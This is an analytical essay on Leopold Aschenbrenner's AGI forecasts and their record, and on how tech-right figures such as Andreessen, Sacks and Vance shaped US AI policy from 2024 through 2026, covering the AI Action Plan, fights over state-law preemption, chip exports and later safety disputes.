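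*From GPT-4 to AGI* begins by counting orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computing power behind the largest models had been growing by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, each year. Better algorithms were also reducing the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Together these give one order of magnitude a year in what the essay calls effective compute, so four years of the trend would give a 10,000-fold increase.

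Aschenbrenner's best guess, however, is a combined gain of about 100,000-fold from algorithms and computing power between GPT-4 and the end of 2027. He estimates 100-fold from algorithms, so he needs 1,000-fold from computing power, which he calls plausible, rather than the 100-fold he calls very likely. Without that extra factor of ten, the total would fall short of the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he wants to match and puts at roughly 30,000-fold to 1,000,000-fold. He also counts from August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4, which gives him more than five years of growth instead of four.

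That step, he says, took models from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. Another could bring them to expert level, especially if developers also remove what he calls obvious handicaps, such as lacking long-term memory and being unable to use a computer. He therefore finds it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI will be able to do all the work of an AI researcher, which is roughly what he means by AGI.

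Aschenbrenner calculates growth in effective compute, but his comparisons of models to schoolchildren are only impressions of ability, so a second increase in compute of the same size may not produce an equal improvement. He admits that the labs were running out of internet text to train on and that progress could stall. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that the forecast rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

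In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines a lab running the equivalent of 100 million automated researchers in place of a few hundred people. He expects them to fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He concedes that they would have no more computing power for experiments than human researchers would, so a million times the effort might yield only ten times the speed. He also says the last tenth of a researcher's job could prove hard to automate, which could delay the speedup by a couple of years. His friend James Bradbury asked why, if more research effort helps so much, tens of thousands of academics contribute so little to progress at the leading labs. Academics may contribute little because they lack the labs' computers, but that suggests computers matter more than the number of researchers.

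None of this would help America much if China could copy it. A finished model is just a large file, and Aschenbrenner complained in *Lock Down the Labs* that researchers were discussing the key ideas at parties. He thought Google DeepMind might have the best security of any lab, but it had placed itself at level 0 on its own scale, where only level 4 gives a chance against the most capable states. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. He also quoted Andreessen, who said he assumed China was already downloading all American AI research every night.

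In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to explain the stakes. The American-led coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31, which he attributes to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. Because superintelligence could compress decades of military research into a few years, he thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive, and could even let one side disable the other's nuclear weapons. But armies also have to build, test and learn to use new weapons, and faster research would not speed up all these steps equally. A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent might also strike first.

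Aschenbrenner wants the United States to lead partly for safety. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to make sure it controlled its systems, while a country two months ahead could not. This only works if the leader will give up part of its lead, and officials who believe that a few months could decide everything will find that hard. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply from the effective altruism movement, argues that treating AI as a matter of national security makes the dangerous race he describes more likely.

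In *The Project*, Leopold Aschenbrenner concludes that some form of government AGI project will exist by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading labs to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), Congress to provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He calls himself a big believer in the private sector, but thinks no startup can protect AGI from spies and no chief executive should control it. He is not confident that the government would manage it well either.

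The model for all this is the Manhattan Project. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) points out that states could control nuclear weapons because the weapons required scarce uranium or plutonium. But anyone who steals an AI model can copy it endlessly, and other researchers can work out an algorithm for themselves.

### How the forecasts have turned out

Many of Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have held up well. He expected models to master GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, within a generation or two. At the time, the best model scored about 60 per cent and experts in the relevant field about 80. Dubach reports a model score of 94 per cent in 2026. Aschenbrenner also predicted large gains from letting models work on a problem for longer before answering, and OpenAI released o1, a model built on that idea, within months. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes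 a New Yorker article reporting that spending on AI infrastructure already rivals the US defence budget, as he had predicted for 2027, and that Chinese spies have targeted AI companies.

His forecasts of the largest training clusters, in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, were accurate at first but now look much too high. The table compares them with Epoch AI's figures for the largest single site, from *Frontier data center power*, and, for 2030, with the trend in its *Trends in AI supercomputers*.

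| Year | Aschenbrenner's forecast | Epoch AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 gigawatt | 0.95 gigawatts (June) |
| 2028 | 10 gigawatts | 1.7 gigawatts (projected for January) |
| 2030 | 100 gigawatts | 9 gigawatts (if the trend continues) |

Aschenbrenner assumed that power would grow tenfold every two years, but Epoch AI found it doubling every year, which is fourfold over two years. A company could train one model across several sites, but that would probably not close a gap this wide. He also suggested that a company such as Google or Microsoft might be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. Google had not reached that when Dubach checked in May.

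The forecast about China is harder to judge. Dubach thinks Chinese labs caught up by reading papers and reverse-engineering American models rather than by stealing secrets, but successful theft would be hard to detect from outside. The deadline for AGI is still a year away, as is the earlier of the two dates for the government project. But by May 2026 the labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions, and Trump had loosened controls on chip exports. Dubach thinks this is because Aschenbrenner's method suits steady trends, such as computing power, better than elections and alliances.

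Aschenbrenner also bet on his forecasts through a hedge fund he launched alongside the essay. According to Varun, it gained 439 per cent in 2026 before losing about $35 billion in July, and was still up 88.5 per cent for the year in November. Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*, reported that the fund had sold its portfolio to the investment firm Citadel. The loss is stronger evidence about his trading than about his forecasts, but the fund gave him a financial interest in people believing them.

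### Influence in Washington

Fortune reports that policymakers and national security officials passed around Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and that Ivanka Trump praised it on social media. An AI governance expert told the magazine that the essay neatly summarized what was already common wisdom inside the labs. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI when Aschenbrenner did, had expected some general or security official to read it and decide to act.

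In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) quotes the recommendation as a sign of growing government interest. It clearly resembles the Project in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, but the commissioners could have got the idea elsewhere. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which mentions the recommendation and the essay together, notes that people in Silicon Valley had discussed such a project for years. The commission also had its own connections to the industry, since one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, was a Trump donor who advised Palantir's chief executive.

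There is good evidence that powerful people read the essay and that investors gave Aschenbrenner money, but much weaker evidence that the essay changed policy in 2024. Aaronson worried that accelerationists in Washington would use the essay whether or not Aschenbrenner agreed with them. They could easily adopt his idea of a race with China and ignore the government project he thought the race required.

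### Two ways to beat China

In *Parting Thoughts*, Aschenbrenner calls the accelerationist movement, e/acc, "a sham". He says its members want to build startups on other companies' models, and that they deny AGI is coming so that they can deny its risks. He is just as dismissive of people who want to pause AI. His own position, "AGI realism", is that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that the dangers are real but manageable.

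Aschenbrenner and a16z both want the United States to stay ahead of China and to remove rules that slow power plant construction, but they disagree about what AI will become. Andreessen and Horowitz expect a powerful general technology that spreads and improves fastest when many companies compete, while Aschenbrenner expects a weapon and would keep the most important research secret and under government command. a16z would see his plan as regulatory capture on the largest possible scale, with a few big labs inside the project and everyone else shut out. The plan would sacrifice competition for little benefit if AI remains a commercial technology, but if AI becomes as decisive as Aschenbrenner expects, governments are very unlikely to leave it to startups.

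### The turn to Trump

Andreessen says he heard something close to Aschenbrenner's plan from the Biden administration, and that it helped turn him towards Trump. Biden's executive order of October 2023 had required developers to report safety tests of their most powerful models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Even GPT-4 fell below that threshold, at between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 operations by the estimates Aschenbrenner uses, and very few startups were anywhere near it. But investors could reasonably fear that the government would later lower the threshold or add to the duties.

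In December 2024, on the journalist Bari Weiss's podcast, Andreessen described meetings in Washington that May. He said officials told him that the government would completely control AI, working with two or three large companies, and that there was no point in funding AI startups because the government would not allow them to exist. He said he and Horowitz left the meetings having decided to endorse Trump. Former Biden officials have disputed his account. It also conflicts with the Biden administration's published policy. Biden had ordered agencies to promote competition in AI, and in July 2024 the Commerce Department advised against restricting open models for the time being. Andreessen may have mistaken an official's speculation about the future for a decision, but without a public record of the meetings, outsiders cannot be sure.

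The public break came over the next few weeks. On 6 June, Sacks held a fundraiser for Trump at his home in San Francisco. Tickets cost up to $300,000, and the event raised about $12 million. On 8 July the Republican platform committee approved a promise to repeal Biden's "dangerous" AI order. Three days later Vance told a Senate hearing that he was wary when the heads of large technology companies asked for AI regulation, because rules made under pressure from incumbents would probably help them more than consumers. This is close to Andreessen's argument about bootleggers. Musk endorsed Trump on 13 July, shortly after a gunman wounded the candidate at a rally. Trump chose Vance as his running mate on 15 July, and Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump on their podcast the next day.

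Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $2.5 million to a committee supporting Trump. Musk gave more than $250 million to help elect Trump and other Republicans, far more than anyone else in the industry. But the movement towards Trump was mainly among rich investors and founders, and most people who worked in technology did not join it. By early September, employees of Google's parent company Alphabet and their families had given a little over $2 million to the campaign of Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, about forty times what they gave to Trump's. Hundreds of venture capitalists signed a pledge to vote for her. Even Horowitz told his staff in October that he and his wife would make a significant donation to her campaign.

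AI was only one of their reasons. On the July podcast, Andreessen called the tax on unrealized gains the last straw, which is hard to reconcile with his later claim that the May meetings on AI had decided it. Most of a16z's political money had gone to the crypto committee, and later in July Trump promised to fire Gary Gensler, the financial regulator whom the crypto industry blamed for its troubles. Karpf thinks the main reason was Lina Khan's enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission, but if so, it is odd that they celebrated Trump's choice of Vance, who had praised Khan, as his running mate. Skilled immigration was another of a16z's aims. In June, Trump said on Sacks's podcast that foreign graduates of American colleges should get permanent residence, but his campaign began qualifying the promise within hours.

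## From ideas to policy and its first tests, 2025 to 2026

### The order and Vance's two speeches

Trump signed the dominance order on 23 January 2025, three days after he returned to office. In February 2019 he had signed an order making it policy to "sustain and enhance" American leadership in AI research and deployment. The key sentence of the 2025 order keeps those two verbs and replaces "leadership" with "dominance". Officials probably just reused the old sentence, so only the word "dominance" could owe anything to Andreessen. The White House also demanded AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", echoing a complaint that conservatives had made about technology companies for years.

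The administration first stated the doctrine in full on 11 February, at an international summit in Paris. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He wanted American AI to be the world's standard, warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry, promised to keep AI free of political bias and insisted that it would never replace human beings.

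Some of Vance's phrases reflected where he had spent the previous decade. He contrasted the "world of bits" with the "world of atoms", as Thiel does, and promised a level playing field for "big tech, little tech", which is a16z's term. He also told the leaders that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, they should ask whom it would benefit. This is Andreessen's argument about bootleggers, which Vance had already used in the Senate in 2024. But the speech also fits an older free-market tradition. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a response from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, describes his vision as one of "permissionless innovation". Libertarian policy writers had used that phrase for more than a decade to mean that people should be free to try a new technology unless someone can show serious harm.

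In March, Vance spoke at a16z's conference. A journalist had written that his Paris speech exposed a tension in Trump's coalition between techno-optimists and the populist right. In *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit*, Vance (2025) called himself "a proud member of both tribes" and argued that globalization had failed both. Rich countries had expected to keep designing products while poorer countries made them, he said, but the poorer countries learned to design them too. He likened cheap labour, whether overseas or from immigration, to a drug that let companies put off innovating. He argued that firms without it will invest in technology that makes each worker more productive, and wages will rise. On this view, tariffs and border controls help both engineers and factory workers.

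The argument about design and manufacturing is plausible. The argument about labour is weaker, because if expensive labour pushes firms to automate, as Vance says of the kiosks at McDonald's, some of the machines will replace people. He also cited bank tellers, who became more productive when cash machines arrived, but left out that American banks have cut many teller jobs since mobile banking spread.

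Vance added that "Marc's manifesto" had moved him, a rare public acknowledgement of influence from someone so senior. But he described it as a manifesto about America and went on to talk about builders, so he may have meant Andreessen's 2020 essay *It's Time to Build* rather than his techno-optimist manifesto.

### Writing the AI Action Plan

The order gave officials 180 days to write an AI plan. Kratsios's Office of Science and Technology Policy led the work, and Dean Ball, who had researched AI policy outside government, did the drafting for most of the process. Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser, signed the introduction. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* also counts Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser and former a16z partner, among the key architects of the administration's AI agenda.

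Ball described the work in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* a few weeks after he left. He says Trump's objective was American AI dominance: "That's it. Period." Ball had done most of the research before he joined, and by late April he had a draft about three-quarters similar to the final version. He spent the next two and a half months winning over the agencies, sending each one mainly the passages that concerned it. His office had also received more than 10,000 public comments, and he found a small number extremely useful, including some on power for data centres. He calls the result the work of many "intellectual entrepreneurial ventures" at once. This is plausible, but his account does not show who persuaded Trump to adopt the objective.

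In one of the comments, *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) asked the federal government to take over the lead on AI policy from the states, support open-source models, and punish harmful uses of AI without regulating how developers build it. They also wanted a national institute to give startups computing power and data, and a clear statement that copyright law allows developers to train models on protected works.

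They got much of this in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan backs open models, partly because startups can use them without depending on a closed provider. It also proposes improving the market for computing power so that startups don't have to sign long contracts with large tech companies. It does not propose the institute or address copyright. It quotes Vance's statement in Paris that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents", an argument Andreessen had popularized in 2023.

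Other companies had as good a claim to have influenced the Plan. In its endorsement in the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), Anthropic says that many of the recommendations reflect its submission. Shared wording would not show who influenced whom either. The office had asked every commenter to include a notice allowing the government to reuse their proposals without attribution, and Lehane (2025) did so when submitting OpenAI's.

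In places the Plan contradicts Andreessen. He had called AI mathematics and code that people control, but the officials wrote that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are "poorly understood" and that technologists often cannot explain a particular output. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived in full by AGORA, calls for government tests of frontier models for cyber and weapons risks, research on controlling AI, and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA by federally funded laboratories. Andreessen had listed risk management among his enemies. Ball had argued before he joined that a Trump administration could take AI safety seriously, and these passages give him some support.

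### Older sources

Much of the doctrine was already common in Washington before the tech right took it up. In 2020, when Kratsios was the government's chief technology officer, Trump's budget office told agencies to avoid a precautionary approach to AI and said they could use federal authority against burdensome state laws. The next year the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, warned that America was not prepared to compete with China. It recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and $32 billion a year for AI research by 2026. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in 2022 that the country needed as large a lead as possible in such technologies, and the Biden administration restricted chip exports to China a few weeks later.

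By 2025 the idea of a race was close to a consensus. The Hill reported that outside observers generally thought the administration was not exaggerating the race or the importance of winning it. The idea gained support in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. a16z cited R1 in its submission. *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025) gave China's rapid progress as one reason Washington had moved from "pause AI" to "win the AI race".

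| Policy in 2025 | Nearest precedent | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|
| "Sustain and enhance" AI dominance | Trump's 2019 order; Andreessen's phrase "global AI dominance" | Strong for the 2019 order, unproven for Andreessen |
| Suspicion of incumbents who ask for rules | Andreessen's bootleggers, by way of Vance | Strong |
| Support for open models | a16z's essays and submission | Fairly strong, though other companies wanted it too |
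| Pressure on states to regulate less | The 2020 budget office guidance; a16z and OpenAI | Strong for both |
| Controls on chips and chipmaking tools | The 2021 commission; Biden's 2022 controls | Strong |
| Tests of frontier models | Biden's AI Safety Institute; Anthropic | Strong, and contrary to Andreessen |

### Chips, nationalization and "techno-realism"

Aschenbrenner's ideas fared worst. He put keeping America's lead above almost everything else, and the Plan described denying adversaries advanced chips as a matter of national security. Yet about a week before the Plan was published, the administration had agreed to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip in China, reversing a ban it had imposed in April. In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue.

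Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that China should depend on American chips, because otherwise it will build its own and flood the market. Ball thinks this is a reasonable strategy if the government specifies how far exported chips may surpass China's best and how many China may buy. He also points out that production is limited, so more chips for China would mean fewer for American companies. The strategy works only if China accepts this dependence, which is doubtful, since Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. Thiel accused Google of near-treason in 2019 over a laboratory in Beijing, and by that standard he could hardly have approved of these sales. They fit better with Andreessen's hope that American AI would eventually dominate inside China too.

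The administration also left AI development to private companies. Under the Plan, the government is a customer, a tester and a provider of secure data centres. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project, but it is meant to give government scientists AI tools and data and does not merge or nationalize any company.

Sacks calls his outlook "techno-realism", and it differs somewhat from Andreessen's accelerationism. In August 2025 he argued on social media that the leading models were clustering at similar levels of ability, and that no company was about to pull away from the rest with a superintelligence. This was a claim about how AI was developing at the time, which new models could disprove, whereas Andreessen believes that technology is good almost by nature.

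### The fight over state laws

State legislatures had more than 780 AI bills before them in March 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025), though most such bills never pass. OpenAI had just asked the federal government to override state laws that might slow innovation. This request was awkward for Vance's argument because an incumbent was asking for fewer rules, which put it on the same side as Little Tech.

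The case for preemption is that a technology company serves the whole country. a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* gives the example of a messaging company that has to offer one version in Florida and another in California. The argument is good for rules about training a model, because a developer trains one model for everybody. It is much weaker for rules about how a hospital or an employer uses AI, since both already follow different laws in different states.

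In May the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214, which included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the ban to federal broadband money. Seventeen Republican governors and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, objected. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI copies of their voices, agreed to a five-year compromise with Cruz and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin was wider than the actual opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost. Still, the tech right had failed to achieve its main aim in a Congress controlled by its own party.

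The Plan, released three weeks later, was milder. It proposed limiting AI funds for states with burdensome rules but promised not to interfere with "prudent" laws. After Republican leaders failed to put a ban into the annual defence bill, Trump signed an order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. A president cannot cancel a state law by himself, so the order depends on judges striking the laws down or states giving them up. In June 2026 Axios reported that Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, was continuing the push for preemption in Congress.

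The industry also began spending on elections. In August 2025 a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend without limit on elections but cannot give money to candidates), with more than $100 million. It reported raising $125 million that year. Its first target was Alex Bores, a Democrat running for Congress who had sponsored New York's AI safety bill. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group.

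Leading the Future borrowed its method from Fairshake, the crypto industry's political committee, which had frightened politicians by spending heavily against a few of them. The method may work less well for AI. Few voters care much about crypto, but many are worried about AI, so attacking a candidate who wants to regulate it can end up promoting that candidate.

### Mythos and after

Sacks gave up the AI post in March 2026. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, reports that Sacks kept direct access to Trump and became co-chair of the president's science council, where Andreessen also has a seat.

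In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at breaking into software that the company gave it only to selected organizations. The administration had treated China as the main danger, but this alarming model came from an American company. In *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, Goldman (2026) quotes Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to Trump, saying in May that future models should be released only after they have "been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". Goldman compares this to Biden's policy, but Hassett's proposal would have gone further, because Biden had required companies to report their safety tests but had not required them to wait for approval.

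Officials had planned a 90-day review of models before release. Sacks and industry leaders objected that three months was a very long time in frontier AI and would let China catch up. Trump signed a weaker order in early June. The objection has some merit, but a review before release delays sales and need not stop a company from training its next model. It would probably have reduced America's lead by less than the critics suggested.

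The administration intervened that same month anyway. Amazon raised safety concerns about Anthropic's models with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models went offline. Axios described the result as effectively a licensing regime that could eventually affect other labs.

Accelerationists complained about this case-by-case approach, and they had a point. A startup can read a published rule and plan around it, but when officials decide each case separately, companies that know a cabinet secretary have an advantage. Lutnick's defenders could say that nobody knew enough in June to write a good rule, and that he was dealing with a specific danger. That would justify acting quickly once, but it is a poor reason for having no rule later.

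In September, warnings about AI from Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, drew wide attention in Washington. The hosts of *All-In*, a podcast Sacks co-hosts, spent much of their next episode calling the reaction an orchestrated "doomer" campaign. Three days later, Trump telephoned Huang, who was on stage at the podcast's annual conference, and told the cheering audience that fears of an AI catastrophe were a "hoax". Four months earlier, an adviser to Trump had wanted companies to prove that their models were safe.

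By then Sacks had endorsed a midterm operation of more than $100 million, intended to advance Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who wanted tougher rules. The tech right's candidates did badly in the November elections, but it is hard to say how much AI contributed, because there was a Democratic wave and Republicans would have lost seats anyway. The committees' win-loss records are also weak evidence, because committees choose whom to support and often prefer either safe seats or very close ones. It would be more informative to compare candidates who had AI money behind them with similar candidates who did not.

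### The split among conservatives

The quarrel that Vance had called "a little overstated" started in December 2024, when populists attacked Krishnan, whom Trump had just appointed, for favouring more skilled immigration, which a16z also wants. The populists largely won that argument, and in September 2025 Trump put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the main visas for skilled workers.

Religious conservatives have had less success. In February 2025 Katherine Boyle, a partner at a16z, proposed an alliance between technology and the family, in which technology would make it easier to work from home and cheaper to educate children. Ehrett (2026) argues in *The Tech–Trad Alliance* that this alliance has already collapsed. He complains that online gambling has spread and access to abortion pills has widened while the technology industry gets its way. He thinks the two sides were bound to split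 because they have incompatible ideas of what a human being is, and AI accelerationism made this conflict impossible to ignore.

Basu, writing three months later, calls the marriage between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley "remarkably durable". The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Basu is mostly describing investors and officials around Trump, and Ehrett complains that only those people benefit. But the collapse was perhaps less inevitable than Ehrett thinks, since conservatives who disagree about human nature have shared a party for decades when each group got something it wanted. Ball expects opposition to AI to appear mostly in local fights against data centres, which people can join without agreeing about human nature.

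The old arguments continued in December 2026. In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed federal rules for the most advanced AI, including outside testing and government power to block risky training. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He may be right that Anthropic would cope with such rules better than a smaller rival, but the rules, like Biden's reporting rule, would affect very few startups.

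Republicans also had a new worry about China. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026), the Republican chairs of two House committees found that American companies, including startups, were adopting Chinese open models because they were cheap and worked well. Their examples included Airbnb and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, both backed by a16z. The chairs wanted to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and build up American ones. In the Plan, officials had written that open models could become global standards and had "geostrategic value" (FedScoop, *Open-source AI could provide 'geostrategic value,' Trump AI plan says*, 2025). Sixteen months later, Chinese developers were gaining much of that value from the startups that the Little Tech agenda was supposed to protect.
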